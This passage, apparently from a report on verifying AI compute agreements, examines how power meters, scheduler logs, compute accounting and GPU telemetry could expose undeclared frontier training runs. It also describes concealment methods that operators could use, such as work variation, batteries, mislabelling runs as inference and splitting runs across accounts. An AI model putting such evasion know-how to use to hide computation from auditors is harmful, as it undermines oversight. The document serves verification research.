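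A utility meter that records every fifteen minutes averages 900 one-second cycles into each reading, and an hourly meter averages 3,600, so even a 30 MW swing every second does not show up in either. Utility control room systems usually update every one to five seconds, which is still too slow, because recording a cycle properly requires more than two readings per cycle.

Some instruments on the transmission grid are fast enough to record a power cycle that repeats once a second. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, studied phasor measurement units, which calculate voltage and current from the electrical waveform and usually report 30, 60 or 120 times a second. In a simulation, a 1 Hz swing was the same size in such a unit's readings as in the full waveform. The relevant standard guarantees accuracy only up to 2 or 5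 Hz, depending on the type of unit, which is enough for a once-a-second cycle. A unit at the point where a campus connects to the grid could therefore record the rhythm of a training run inside. The study was about protecting the grid and did not test whether the readings could identify training.

These units can misrepresent faster oscillations. In October 2024, one recorded a 7.5 Hz oscillation of 25 MW at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas. A waveform recorder at the same place showed that the oscillation was actually about 23 Hz and 50 MW. The unit's readings were too far apart to follow the fast cycle, so the cycle appeared slower, an effect called aliasing. The unit's internal filter also reduced the oscillation's apparent size.

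Utilities have their own reasons to monitor these swings. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has proposed that a large load should not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. The American Transmission Company has proposed a limit of 25 MW on oscillations faster than 0.1 Hz. A 150 MW run whose power fell by 30% in every cycle would swing by 45 MW, exceeding both limits.

A domestic regulator might be able to use the utility's instruments, but a foreign verifier would want its own meter. Ten readings a second come to 864,000 a day, or a few megabytes, so the amount of data would not be an obstacle. By comparison, Dominion Energy's trial of continuous waveform recording at 66 substations produced 3.9 million megabytes a day.

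### The simulated data center

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They had no power readings from a real training facility, so they tested it on simulated readings. In each simulated site, one large training run accounts for 90% of the AI load. Four smaller training jobs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. In the honest version of the site, inference replaces the large run, while the eight small jobs continue.

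The model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which examines whether AI data centers could destabilize a power grid. In the model, each run repeats a cycle at its own frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle, and power then falls by about 30% while they exchange results. Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements, but they estimated the 90% share themselves. They could not compare the results with data from a real facility, but researchers at Meta and Amazon's cloud business reviewed the simulated loads and found them consistent with their experience.

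Kimpson and colleagues' only change was to let the cadence drift. In a real run, an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for tens of seconds to hours.

They also had to build their own model of the power that inference uses, which they have not checked against measurements. The simulated power fluctuates randomly over a wide range of frequencies, with short bursts when prompts arrive. They deliberately made it noisy by treating all inference at the site as one service. A real site would run many independent copies of an AI model, whose fluctuations would partly cancel. The noise makes training harder to detect, but they also assume that inference has no regular rhythm, which makes training easier to detect.

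### How the detector works

The detector follows a rhythm that may slowly speed up or slow down. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers have used to track faint tones in sonar recordings and physicists have used to search for gravitational waves. The analysis has five steps:

1. The meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes, and the software cuts the record into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
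2. For each frame, the software calculates a spectrum, which gives the strength of the variation at each frequency. It keeps 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It calculates how far each frequency stands out from the others in the same frame.
4. It chooses one frequency in each frame to form the path with the highest score. Frequencies that stand out raise the score, and jumps between frequencies lower it.
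5. It reports training if the score is above a threshold.

Two formulas define the score:

contrast = ln(strength at one frequency ÷ median strength in that frame)

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − total steps moved) ÷ number of frames

One step is the gap between neighboring frequencies, 0.0625 Hz. Suppose a run's cadence is 7.4 times as strong as the median in all 36 frames, which gives a contrast of 2 in each frame. If the cadence moves by one step 18 times, the score is (36 × 2 − 18) ÷ 36 = 1.5.

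Inference usually scores lower because its strongest frequency changes at random from frame to frame. A path loses points for jumping if it follows those changes, and collects little contrast if it stays at one frequency. One simulated inference record scored 0.73. The team set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of the honest records exceeded.

### Detection rates and the meter they require

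When nobody tried to conceal the training, the tracker detected every simulated run whose cadence was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the cadence drifted by just 0.1 Hz. Each rate comes from 200 simulated records of training and 200 of honest operation, so a 1% false-alarm rate means that two honest records were wrongly flagged.

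The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

| Meter | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | close to 100% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| 1 reading a second | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds | no better than chance |

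A meter that averages power over one second cannot detect a 1 Hz training rhythm, even if it reports 20 readings a second, because each reading covers a whole cycle and the high and low phases cancel out.

Two readings a second is probably too few in practice. That result relies on aliasing, because half of the simulated cadences are too fast for such a meter and appear at a lower frequency instead. Many meters filter out fast variation to prevent this. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band. Without a filter, a meter taking two readings a second could turn the 23 Hz oscillation at the Texas mine into a false rhythm below 1 Hz. The ten readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues expect from a realistic agreement would be enough if the meter had a filter.

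The site's electrical equipment can also weaken the signal. If it removed at least 90% of the variation near 1 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

### From five minutes to a day

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a meter that runs all day. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one test. They compare each window's score with 5,000 honest ones and find p, roughly the share of honest windows that scored at least as high. Each window then contributes a factor:

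factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A score in the top 1% of honest windows gives a factor of 5, while a score in the middle gives 0.7. The software multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that outscored all 5,000 honest ones would have a factor of 35, so an obvious run could set off the alarm with two such windows in a row, or ten minutes of data.

The intended false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and the test raised three alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation. The rate stays at 0.1% however long a single test continues, provided that the honest windows are independent. But a verifier could not leave one test running for months, because the product shrinks toward zero during honest operation and a training run that began later would take a long time to bring it back up. If the verifier restarted the test every day, one meter would give a false alarm about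 every three years. A hundred meters across a provider's fleet would give about 37 a year, and the verifier would need some other way to investigate each one.

### Attempts to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector against eight classes of concealment by an operator who knows exactly how the detector works. The operator can change the work and its schedule but can't tamper with the meter. The table gives the lowest detection rate for each class over five-minute windows, still with a 1% false-alarm rate.

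| Class | Lowest detection rate | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work variation, strongest form | 27% | 93% more computation |
| Work variation, other form | 45% | 267% more computation |
| Period jitter | 76% | 159% more time |
| Cadence drift | 97% | up to several times the training time |
| Phase slip, relocation, harmonic smoothing, shape filling, dilution | 100% | measured only for shape filling |

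Only work variation, which changes the amount of work in each cycle, hid a large share of the windows, and its strongest form hid 73%. It didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same computation. A small language model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Retuning the training settings reduced the extra computation only to 81%.

An operator has to stay hidden for the whole run, so the results over a full day matter more. Within an hour, the combined test caught 44% of the runs that used the strongest form. That rose to 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Within six hours, the test also caught every run that used the other form.

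Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining 13%. Of 200 simulated runs, 26 went undetected all day, and for 25 of those the evidence was not growing on average, so the same test would probably never catch them, even if they ran for several months. A more complete version of the tracker, which adds up the evidence from every possible path, raised detection of the strongest form only from 28% to 36% of windows.

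A 93% penalty would make the run easier to find in other ways. A run planned for 100 days at 150 MW would need 193 days at the same power, or about 290 MW to finish in 100 days. Either way, it would use 0.69 TWh instead of 0.36 TWh and nearly twice as many accelerator-hours, all of which the operator would have to explain.

Nobody yet knows whether the penalty would be that large for a frontier model. The test model had 30 million parameters and trained on 400 million tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^16 operations, less than a billionth of the 10^26 threshold. The penalty arises because doubling the data in a training step less than doubles the progress, and the size of this effect varies from model to model. A standard formula is a poor basis for estimating the penalty at frontier scale, because it predicted 163% for the other form of work variation, while the team measured 267%.

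### A run on a mixed campus

A run that takes 90% of the AI load is plausible at a site like Colossus but not on a campus that also serves customers. Kimpson and colleagues tested smaller shares, going down in stages to 20%, and the tracker still detected every run. But they gave the freed power to the eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs instead of to inference. When the main run had 20% of the load, each of those jobs had 10% and its own rhythm, so the tracker may sometimes have followed one of them instead of the main run.

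In a separate test, a training run made up half the metered load and unrelated work made up the rest. Three classifiers detected the run every time, using more features of the power record than the tracker's score uses. Neither test covered a run that makes up less than half the load, with inference or ordinary cloud computing making up the rest.

The training run's share of a real campus's power could be far below half. In the earlier example of a 300 MW run split evenly among ten 400 MW sites, it was 7.5%, or 30 MW per site. With the 30% drop assumed in the simulation, the run's power at each site would swing by 9 MW.

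Whether a meter could detect that 9 MW swing depends on how much the other 370 MW varies. If the rest of the site were 37,000 servers that each varied independently by 4 kW, their total would typically vary by 4 kW × √37,000, or about 0.8 MW, and the swing would stand out clearly. If all 370 MW were inference that fluctuated as strongly as in the simulation, the load would vary by well over 100 MW and could hide the swing. The real figure must lie between these extremes, and finding it would take measurements at a working campus. A chart from Google, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reproduce, gives fluctuations of about 1.5 MW for a cloud data center and 15 MW for an AI one. This suggests that ordinary cloud work would do little to hide the swing, but the chart does not separate inference from training.

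The simulation also treats everything at the site except the AI chips as a constant load. On a real campus, cooling equipment and ordinary servers would add their own fluctuations.

Placing meters closer to the chips would undo much of the dilution. A 30 MW part of a run would fill one building at Meta's GB200 site, and a meter on that building would record little else. But every extra meter adds false alarms.

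The method is much less useful at a site that has declared some training than at one that has declared only inference. On a campus where the operator has declared fine-tuning or smaller training jobs, the tracker should find a rhythm every day. Its score does not show which job produced the rhythm or how large that job was, and an energy reading gives only a loose limit on its size.

### Slow and asynchronous runs

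The search band covers cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss frontier runs with longer steps, such as the 4.8-second steps in Epoch AI's 10 GW example. A five-second cycle (0.2 Hz) would also produce weaker variation at multiples of its frequency, such as 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, which fall within the band. The tracker might follow one of those, but the team did not test this.

A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame contains sixteen one-second cycles but only three full five-second cycles, so it would take an 80-second frame to contain sixteen five-second cycles. Reinforcement learning steps can take far longer, and a five-minute window would not cover even one of the long steps in the Cantonese project.

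The detector also assumes that the chips work in step, and Kimpson and colleagues make no claims about fully asynchronous training. They did simulate one run with very irregular timing, which they labelled asynchronous, and the three classifiers detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of records. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo may be easier to detect than the word "asynchronous" suggests, because only the groups of chips are out of step with one another. If the chips within a group still compute and exchange results together, a meter at one site could record that group's rhythm even when no other site shares it.

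### Other loads with a rhythm

Any load that repeats about once a second can set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. All three classifiers labelled at least 97% of each load's records as training. Better analysis could not separate training from a load with exactly the same power pattern, because the meter records only power.

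Some of these loads occur in practice. The power controller on an NVIDIA A100 produces an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz when the chip's workload varies. That should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate chips are not synchronized. Inference is a more serious concern. An operator that processes a large batch of documents overnight may repeat the same calculation at regular intervals. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that services for reasoning models often spread each model over many servers, which makes the load more like training. If inference becomes more synchronized, honest providers will set off more alarms.

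A verifier could keep a list of the known rhythms at each site and ignore them, as physicists do with equipment noise in gravitational-wave searches. It would need access to the site to compile the list, and each entry could cause the detector to miss a real run with a similar rhythm.

The threshold also has to be set using data from the site, since real inference will not match the simulation exactly. The verifier needs power records that it knows contain no undeclared training, because the rhythm of a hidden run would raise the threshold.

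### Power smoothing and batteries

Large power swings at the wrong frequency can damage generators, so even honest operators smooth them. Choukse and colleagues tested giving the chips extra work whenever their power dropped, which slowed training by less than 5% but wasted energy. NVIDIA's GB200 has a built-in alternative, a minimum power level that the chip maintains between bursts of work. In a simulation, setting that minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power made a job use 10.5% more energy.

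Neither method necessarily removes the rhythm. Brief peaks can take a GB200 to 110% of its rated power, so even when the minimum power is set as high as possible, its power can vary by 20% of the rating. On a 100 MW job, that could be a swing of up to 20 MW. In the detection study, shape filling, which similarly raises power during the low phase, did not hide any runs.

Batteries could remove the signal completely by charging when the chips draw less power and discharging when they draw more. xAI installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at Colossus to handle such fluctuations. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load, but they accept that one would erase the signal at the facility's meter. Such a battery would not slow training, although the operator would pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in each cycle.

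They propose putting a second meter between the battery and the chips, where the load still shows the rhythm of training. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. Either meter is practical if the battery serves a whole building or row of racks. But Choukse and colleagues conclude that energy storage is best placed inside each rack, in which case the verifier would need a meter closer to the chips than the detection study assumes.

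Meta's GB200 site has more than a thousand racks, so metering all of them would be a much larger job than clamping one meter to a supply cable. Metering a random sample might be enough. If a run used a fifth of the racks, meters on 20 randomly chosen racks would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). This doesn't hold if the operator can find out which racks have meters and move the run to the others.

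## Auditing workload schedulers and usage logs

A meter on a rack can suggest that its chips are training a model, but it can't show which job they are running or whose it is. The operator's workload scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, records both, along with which chips each job used and when. An auditor with those logs could try to account for all of a fleet's accelerator time and check whether enough is left over for a hidden run.

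### What a scheduler records

Google's scheduler is Borg. Kubernetes, an open-source system that grew out of Google's experience with Borg, is common in commercial clouds, and Slurm is common on research supercomputers. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes scheduling in the TPU fleet that Google uses for its own projects. Each job request specifies the number and type of chips, how they are linked and sometimes where they are. If no suitable group is free, the scheduler may interrupt other jobs to free one. It usually interrupts medium-sized jobs, because very large ones take a lot of resources to restart and very small ones finish soon anyway.

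A training job that needs 8,000 chips would leave a record at every step:

| Step | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A researcher or customer submits a program and asks for 8,000 chips | Account, time, resources requested |
| Allocation | The scheduler reserves chips, and the job starts once it has all 8,000 | Machines assigned, start time, jobs interrupted |
| Execution | The chips load the program and data and begin work | Telemetry, failures, restarts |
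| Checkpoint | The job saves a copy of the model so that it can resume after a failure | Files in storage, with sizes and times |
| Release and billing | The job ends and the scheduler frees the chips | End time, accelerator-hours charged to a customer or department |

Operators don't necessarily keep all of their scheduler and usage records. Slurm can record every job's user, machines and times in an accounting database. Kubernetes deletes its event records after an hour by default, so an operator that wants a history has to copy them elsewhere. Before the audit period begins, an auditor therefore needs to agree with the operator on which records it will keep.

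Checkpoints are useful evidence of training because training repeatedly saves new versions of a model, while inference mostly reads a finished one. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up at least 4 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If a run saved it every hour for 100 days, the storage system would log at least 9,600 terabytes of writes, even if the job deleted each old copy.

### Balancing the account

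Researchers call this kind of audit compute accounting. To rule out a forbidden run, the declared workloads have to add up to the data centers' full capacity, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains. In accelerator-hours, the account is:

installed accelerators × hours = declared training + inference + research + idle + repair + unexplained

A fleet of 1 million accelerators has 2.4 billion accelerator-hours in 100 days. A hidden run on 100,000 of them for the whole period would use 240 million, or 10%. The operator's account might look like this, with invented but plausible shares:

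| Entry | Accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 600 million | 25% |
| Inference | 960 million | 40% |
| Research | 480 million | 20% |
| Idle | 192 million | 8% |
| Repair | 96 million | 4% |
| Unexplained | 72 million | 3% |

The operator could have hidden the run by entering some of its hours under other headings, even though the unexplained hours are too few to hold all of it. The run needs 168 million hours more than the unexplained entry holds, or 7% of the fleet's time. The auditor can exclude the run only by showing that false entries elsewhere total less than that. If 9% of the fleet's time were unexplained, false entries of just 1% would be enough to hide the run.

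A smaller run is harder to rule out. Under the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4, a run at the 10^26 threshold needs about 69 million accelerator-hours, so it would fit inside the unexplained 3%.

The length of the audit period also matters. The same fleet has 8.76 billion accelerator-hours in a year, and the 100,000-chip run would use only 2.7% of them. An auditor could not rule out the run if 3% of the hours in an annual account were unexplained. In monthly accounts, however, the run would take up 10% of the hours in each full month it was active.

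The auditor also needs to know how the unexplained hours are distributed across the fleet. Seventy-two million hours could mean that 30,000 neighboring accelerators are missing from the records for all 100 days, or that every accelerator in the fleet has 43 unexplained minutes a day. The scattered minutes would be of little use for training.

Some idle chip-time is normal. Wongpanich and colleagues measure the share of chip-time in Google's fleet that goes to jobs with all the chips they need, and report more than 95% for jobs of every size. The remainder includes chips that wait while the scheduler gathers the rest of a job's group, and some that Google keeps free for urgent work. In the example fleet, 5% would be 120 million hours, more than a threshold run needs. Even an honest operator's log could therefore have an idle entry large enough to hide such a run.

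### Converting hours into FLOP

A legal limit in FLOP requires another step. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers report each customer's total using the formula:

FLOP = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilization is the main source of error. In the 72 million unexplained hours, H100s could have done 0.8 × 10^26 operations at 30% utilization or 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%, which fall on opposite sides of the 10^26 threshold. A cautious auditor would assume that hidden work ran at the chips' peak speed. At that speed, 28 million hours are enough to reach the threshold, so unexplained hours have to stay below 1.2% of the fleet's time.

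If a provider has no direct measurement, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a standard utilization or infer one from power use. The A100 measurements discussed earlier suggest that power use is a poor guide to utilization, since the energy per operation varies so much. Google's engineers have a better method for their own jobs. They estimate the operations a program needs from its code, before the compiler rearranges it, and compare how long those operations would take at peak speed with how long the job took. An outside auditor would need access to the code to do the same.

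Counting the operations a chip performs can overstate the size of a run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count by a third, from about six operations per parameter per token to eight. The auditor and the operator have to agree on whether to include repeated operations.

Auditors need to account for the hours used on each generation of chips in a fleet separately. If the unexplained hours were all on chips twice as fast as an H100, they could allow twice as much computation as the same number of hours on H100s.

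### Checking the entries

An audit starts with the inventory, because a chip missing from it could run all year without being counted. The auditor compares purchase orders, delivery records and serial numbers with the machines in the racks. This resembles how international inspectors account for nuclear material, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as a common model for AI inspections. According to the same paper, physical inspections are feasible today but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring.

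Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for already shipped servers during an inspection. An operator could likewise list a dummy server as idle and use the real one elsewhere, so inspectors need to check that the machines run.

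The auditor then compares records that different departments keep for different purposes. Every accelerator should have exactly one status at any moment. Hours in the scheduler's log should match hours on invoices, after allowing for customers who reserve machines and leave them idle. Accelerators logged as under repair should have a fault report and almost no network traffic. In the example, the repair entry implies that 40,000 accelerators are out of service at any time, and orders for spare parts should reflect that number.

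No auditor could examine every job, and choosing jobs at random would work badly. If the hidden run were one job among a million, a random sample of 1,000 would include it only 0.1% of the time. It is better to choose random accelerator-hours and examine whichever job was using each one. If the run used a share *f* of the hours, then:

chance that *n* samples all miss the run = (1 − *f*)^*n*

For the 100,000-accelerator run, *f* is 10%, and 29 samples bring the chance of missing it below 5%. A threshold run, with 2.9% of the hours, would need about 100 samples to reach the same level. Dividing a run into many small jobs does not change these numbers, because its share of the hours stays the same.

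The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes the run whenever a sample includes it. If the auditor believes a false label three times out of four, the 10% run needs about 120 samples instead of 29. Most of the work is therefore establishing, for each sample, who requested the job, what program it ran, what files it wrote and who used the results. The auditor should choose the samples only after the operator has handed over a fixed copy of the log, so that the operator can't prepare the chosen entries.

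Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that firmware on each chip save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory about once every ten days, at random times. An inspector would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that match them. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, Shavit calculates that a 90% chance of detection within a month of the run's end would require 60 inspections a year if the owner had 100,000 chips. A fleet of 10 million chips would require about 6,000, so the example fleet would require about 600.

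These numbers are small, but the method guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit can't show that it did. Chipmakers would also have to add the firmware the method requires. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and expected that owners would have to exempt some chips at first.

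### Jobs labelled as inference

Inference is the largest entry in the example, and overstating it by a third would hide the whole 240-million-hour run. Google already sorts its jobs into training, real-time serving and bulk inference, which processes large batches of inputs with no user waiting. An auditor would have to check these labels, and the best evidence is what happened to the output.

A public service has records of requests, replies and usually payments. The auditor could measure how much text an accelerator produces in an hour and calculate how many hours the recorded replies needed. The match won't be exact, because servers sit idle when demand is low. DeepSeek's servers were free about 18% of the time over a day. At that rate, about 175 million of the 960 million inference hours would have no matching replies, more than twice what a threshold run needs. The auditor would have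 to check that these hours fell at night and at weekends, when users were away.

A company may run bulk inference internally, with no outside users, to generate trial answers for reinforcement learning. An auditor would need to trace the output files and, if a training run used them, count the inference hours as part of that run.

Software that recognizes a workload from utilization and network readings could help choose which jobs to examine. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers that distinguished AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy, but warns that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. If such software wrongly flagged 5% of the honest inference in the example, that would be 48 million accelerator-hours, equal to 20,000 accelerators running for the whole period.

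Scher and Thiergart suggest designing the network so that chips labelled as inference chips can't be used for conventional training. An operator could divide them into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text but not the data that chips exchange in conventional training. The idea still looks workable for text even though low-communication training has improved. If 128 chips produced a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, they would need 32 million bits per second, about a sixtieth of the speed of the slowest connection in Google DeepMind's four-region test. Services that send images or video would need faster links, and the operator could no longer switch the chips to training at night.

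### What a provider can see of a customer's work

When the run belongs to a customer, the provider's own records cover only part of it. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on privacy policies and interviews with providers, sets out what they usually hold:

| Information | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, though a customer can falsify much of it |
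| Machines rented and hours used | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it |
| Power use and network traffic of the cluster | Yes, for maintenance |
| Utilization and memory traffic of each chip | At some providers |
| Code, data and training settings | No |

A customer that reserves a large cluster can run its own scheduler on it. The provider's log may then contain a single entry, such as 50,000 H100s for 100 days, while the customer's log lists the individual jobs. An auditor can calculate only an upper limit on computation from the provider's entry, in this case about 4.3 × 10^26 operations at peak speed. The customer could have used the cluster for a frontier training run, many small runs or a chatbot, and the auditor needs records from both companies to determine which.

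### Runs split among accounts or providers

A developer could also divide a run among several accounts so that none looks large. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with breaking up a bank transfer to stay under a reporting limit. They consider dividing a run in sequence, with each account continuing from the last one's partly trained model; dividing it in parallel, with accounts exchanging updates; and disguising training as other work.

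Under the proposed defense, providers first flag any workload that is large, fast or closely networked enough to be part of a training run. The size cutoff is about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold. For each customer, providers then add up the flagged workloads that run one after another, and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If a total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it within a few years, someone investigates.

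Seferis and Fist argue that disguise would not defeat this method, because a developer can add fake activity to a run but can't remove the computation it needs. Splitting the run into parts that train in parallel is a greater threat. They cite experiments that cut communication between the parts 500-fold, but argue that a frontier model would still exchange a conspicuous amount of data. In the 2-trillion-parameter example, that cut leaves about 13 billion bits per second, which a provider that meters traffic would record. They accept that the method fails if the parts can train while exchanging almost no data.

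Seferis and Fist argue all this from assumptions and have not tested it on real workloads. The speed limit also looks hard to use. Reaching 10^26 operations in three years takes only about 1,060 H100s at peak speed. A closely networked inference service of that size would exceed all the limits within 11 days and count as training, and a provider with a million accelerators has room for more than 900 services of that size. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs, but somebody would have to investigate each alarm.

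The second stage also checks each customer separately, so the provider has to know when two accounts belong to the same developer. A developer could hide the connection by using a shell company with its own bank account, unless the provider traced the company's owners. For runs spread over several providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a shared system like the one US banks use to exchange information about suspected fraud. Providers would report large customers' totals twice a year. A 100-day run could finish before it was reported, but the reports would still help establish who was responsible.

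### Who could demand the records

US state laws give auditors access to AI developers but not clearly to workload schedulers. Illinois goes furthest by requiring a yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its act and up to $3 million for later ones. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the act sets requirements for auditors' access and record-keeping. But a provider that only rents out machines is not the company under audit.

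It is also unclear who would do the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the Illinois act relies on a profession that doesn't exist. California has started to build one through new laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

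The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over companies that supply general-purpose models. From August 2026, the Commission can demand technical documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. For the largest models, those documents include the computation used in training. The Commission can also evaluate the models. These powers apply to the model's supplier, so the Commission could obtain Google's records of a Google model more easily than a cloud provider's records of a customer.

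US export law could apply to cloud providers, but as of July 2026 it did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. Avellar and Grunewald note that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, could make limits on cloud use a condition of a chip export license. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau wider authority. The bureau already requires some approved data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Investigators with a specific suspicion could also seek records from cloud providers, which already hand them over when the law compels them.

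Avellar and Grunewald class audits of provisioned computing as novel, meaning export officials do not use them yet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information, and that deeper access usually depends on private contracts. They list compute allocation among the records auditors should see. The analysis of Google's TPU fleet shows that a hyperscaler can produce much of the data for a full account, but Google's engineers did the analysis to improve efficiency. They did not publish the hours in each category or any figures for cloud customers.

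### Confidentiality

Providers have good reasons to resist such audits. A competitor could learn from a dated list of large jobs when a new model was likely to be ready and how much it cost. Cloud contracts bar providers from inspecting customers' code or data without permission. Details of which machines hold a valuable model would help someone trying to steal it. The problem is worse between governments, and Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

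The simplest way to protect confidential information is to share less of it. An auditor can reconcile most of the account using accelerator-hours and job categories, without seeing code. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers. Each customer's identifier would have to be the same at every provider so that auditors could total its usage across them. For sampled jobs, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

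Those arrangements require trust in the auditor, which a rival state would not have. Confidential computing, a security feature of chips such as the H100, might reduce the need for that trust by letting a customer prove certain facts about a program while keeping the code and data hidden. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that customers could use it to prove facts about their training, but notes that nobody had fully tested such uses in working data centers. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. The operator's records would go in, and only the result of an agreed check would come out. Somebody would first have to build it, and both governments would have to trust its hardware.

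### The operator writes the logs

All of these checks use records from the operator's own systems. An operator hiding a run could change the job's label, delete its entry or start it on chips that the scheduler lists as under repair. It would then have to make the billing, storage, network and repair records agree, which takes more work and involves more people who might reveal the run. If the run belongs to a customer, the customer's records have to match as well. A hyperscaler hiding its own run controls nearly all of these systems, and the methods for catching customers who split their runs assume that the provider is honest.

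The operator could regularly give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which would make the log harder to change later because an edited version would no longer match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would extend fingerprinting to all the traffic that enters and leaves a data center. But a fingerprint of the log would not reveal entries that were already false when it was taken.

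A power meter also cannot confirm that the declared work ran, as Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they judge not yet feasible. Until it is, an operator could record the 240 million hours of the hidden run as inference from the first day, and the account would still balance.

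## Checking the logs against independent measurements

An operator that logs 240 million accelerator-hours of training as inference can make its total hours add up, but it still has to explain how the chips behaved. A verifier can measure that behavior or repeat some of the logged work. Software can collect the chips' own readings, but measuring a chip's current requires a probe inside the server. Re-running a job requires the operator's data and models, and recording all traffic into and out of a cluster requires control of every cable.

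### Readings from the chips

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a GPU's built-in telemetry is enough to recognize training. The researchers collected nine readings every second: how busy the chip was, how busy its memory was, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip. These readings reveal nothing about the model or its training data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip.

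The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, and 421 of those were disguised. They then built a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees and tested it on runs it had not been fitted to. It correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows as training or not training. For undisguised work, accuracy stayed above 99% even on GPU models left out of the fitting data, which matters for a fleet with several generations of chips. They did not test TPUs.

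The classifier also flagged 3.1% of the windows that contained no training. At that rate, it would flag about 29 million inference hours in the example fleet, so a verifier would have to start with large groups of chips flagged together.

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. To simulate meeting a new disguise, they tested each family on a classifier fitted to all the others. Average accuracy was 95.2%, excluding the hardest class, in which the person designing the disguise knew how the classifier worked. Detection rates in that class ranged from 43% to 87%, but rose to 100% when the classifier was also fitted to examples of the same disguise. Disguises spread over several GPUs were easier to detect, with rates of at least 99.6%, but the largest servers tested had only eight GPUs.

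All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A customer who controls only its own programs can't alter them, so a provider could use such a classifier to check its customers. A hyperscaler hiding its own run controls the software that reports the readings, and could send invented ones or replay a recording of honest work. The method therefore presupposes three protections:

- **A protected reading path:** the operator's software cannot change a reading between the sensor and the monitor.
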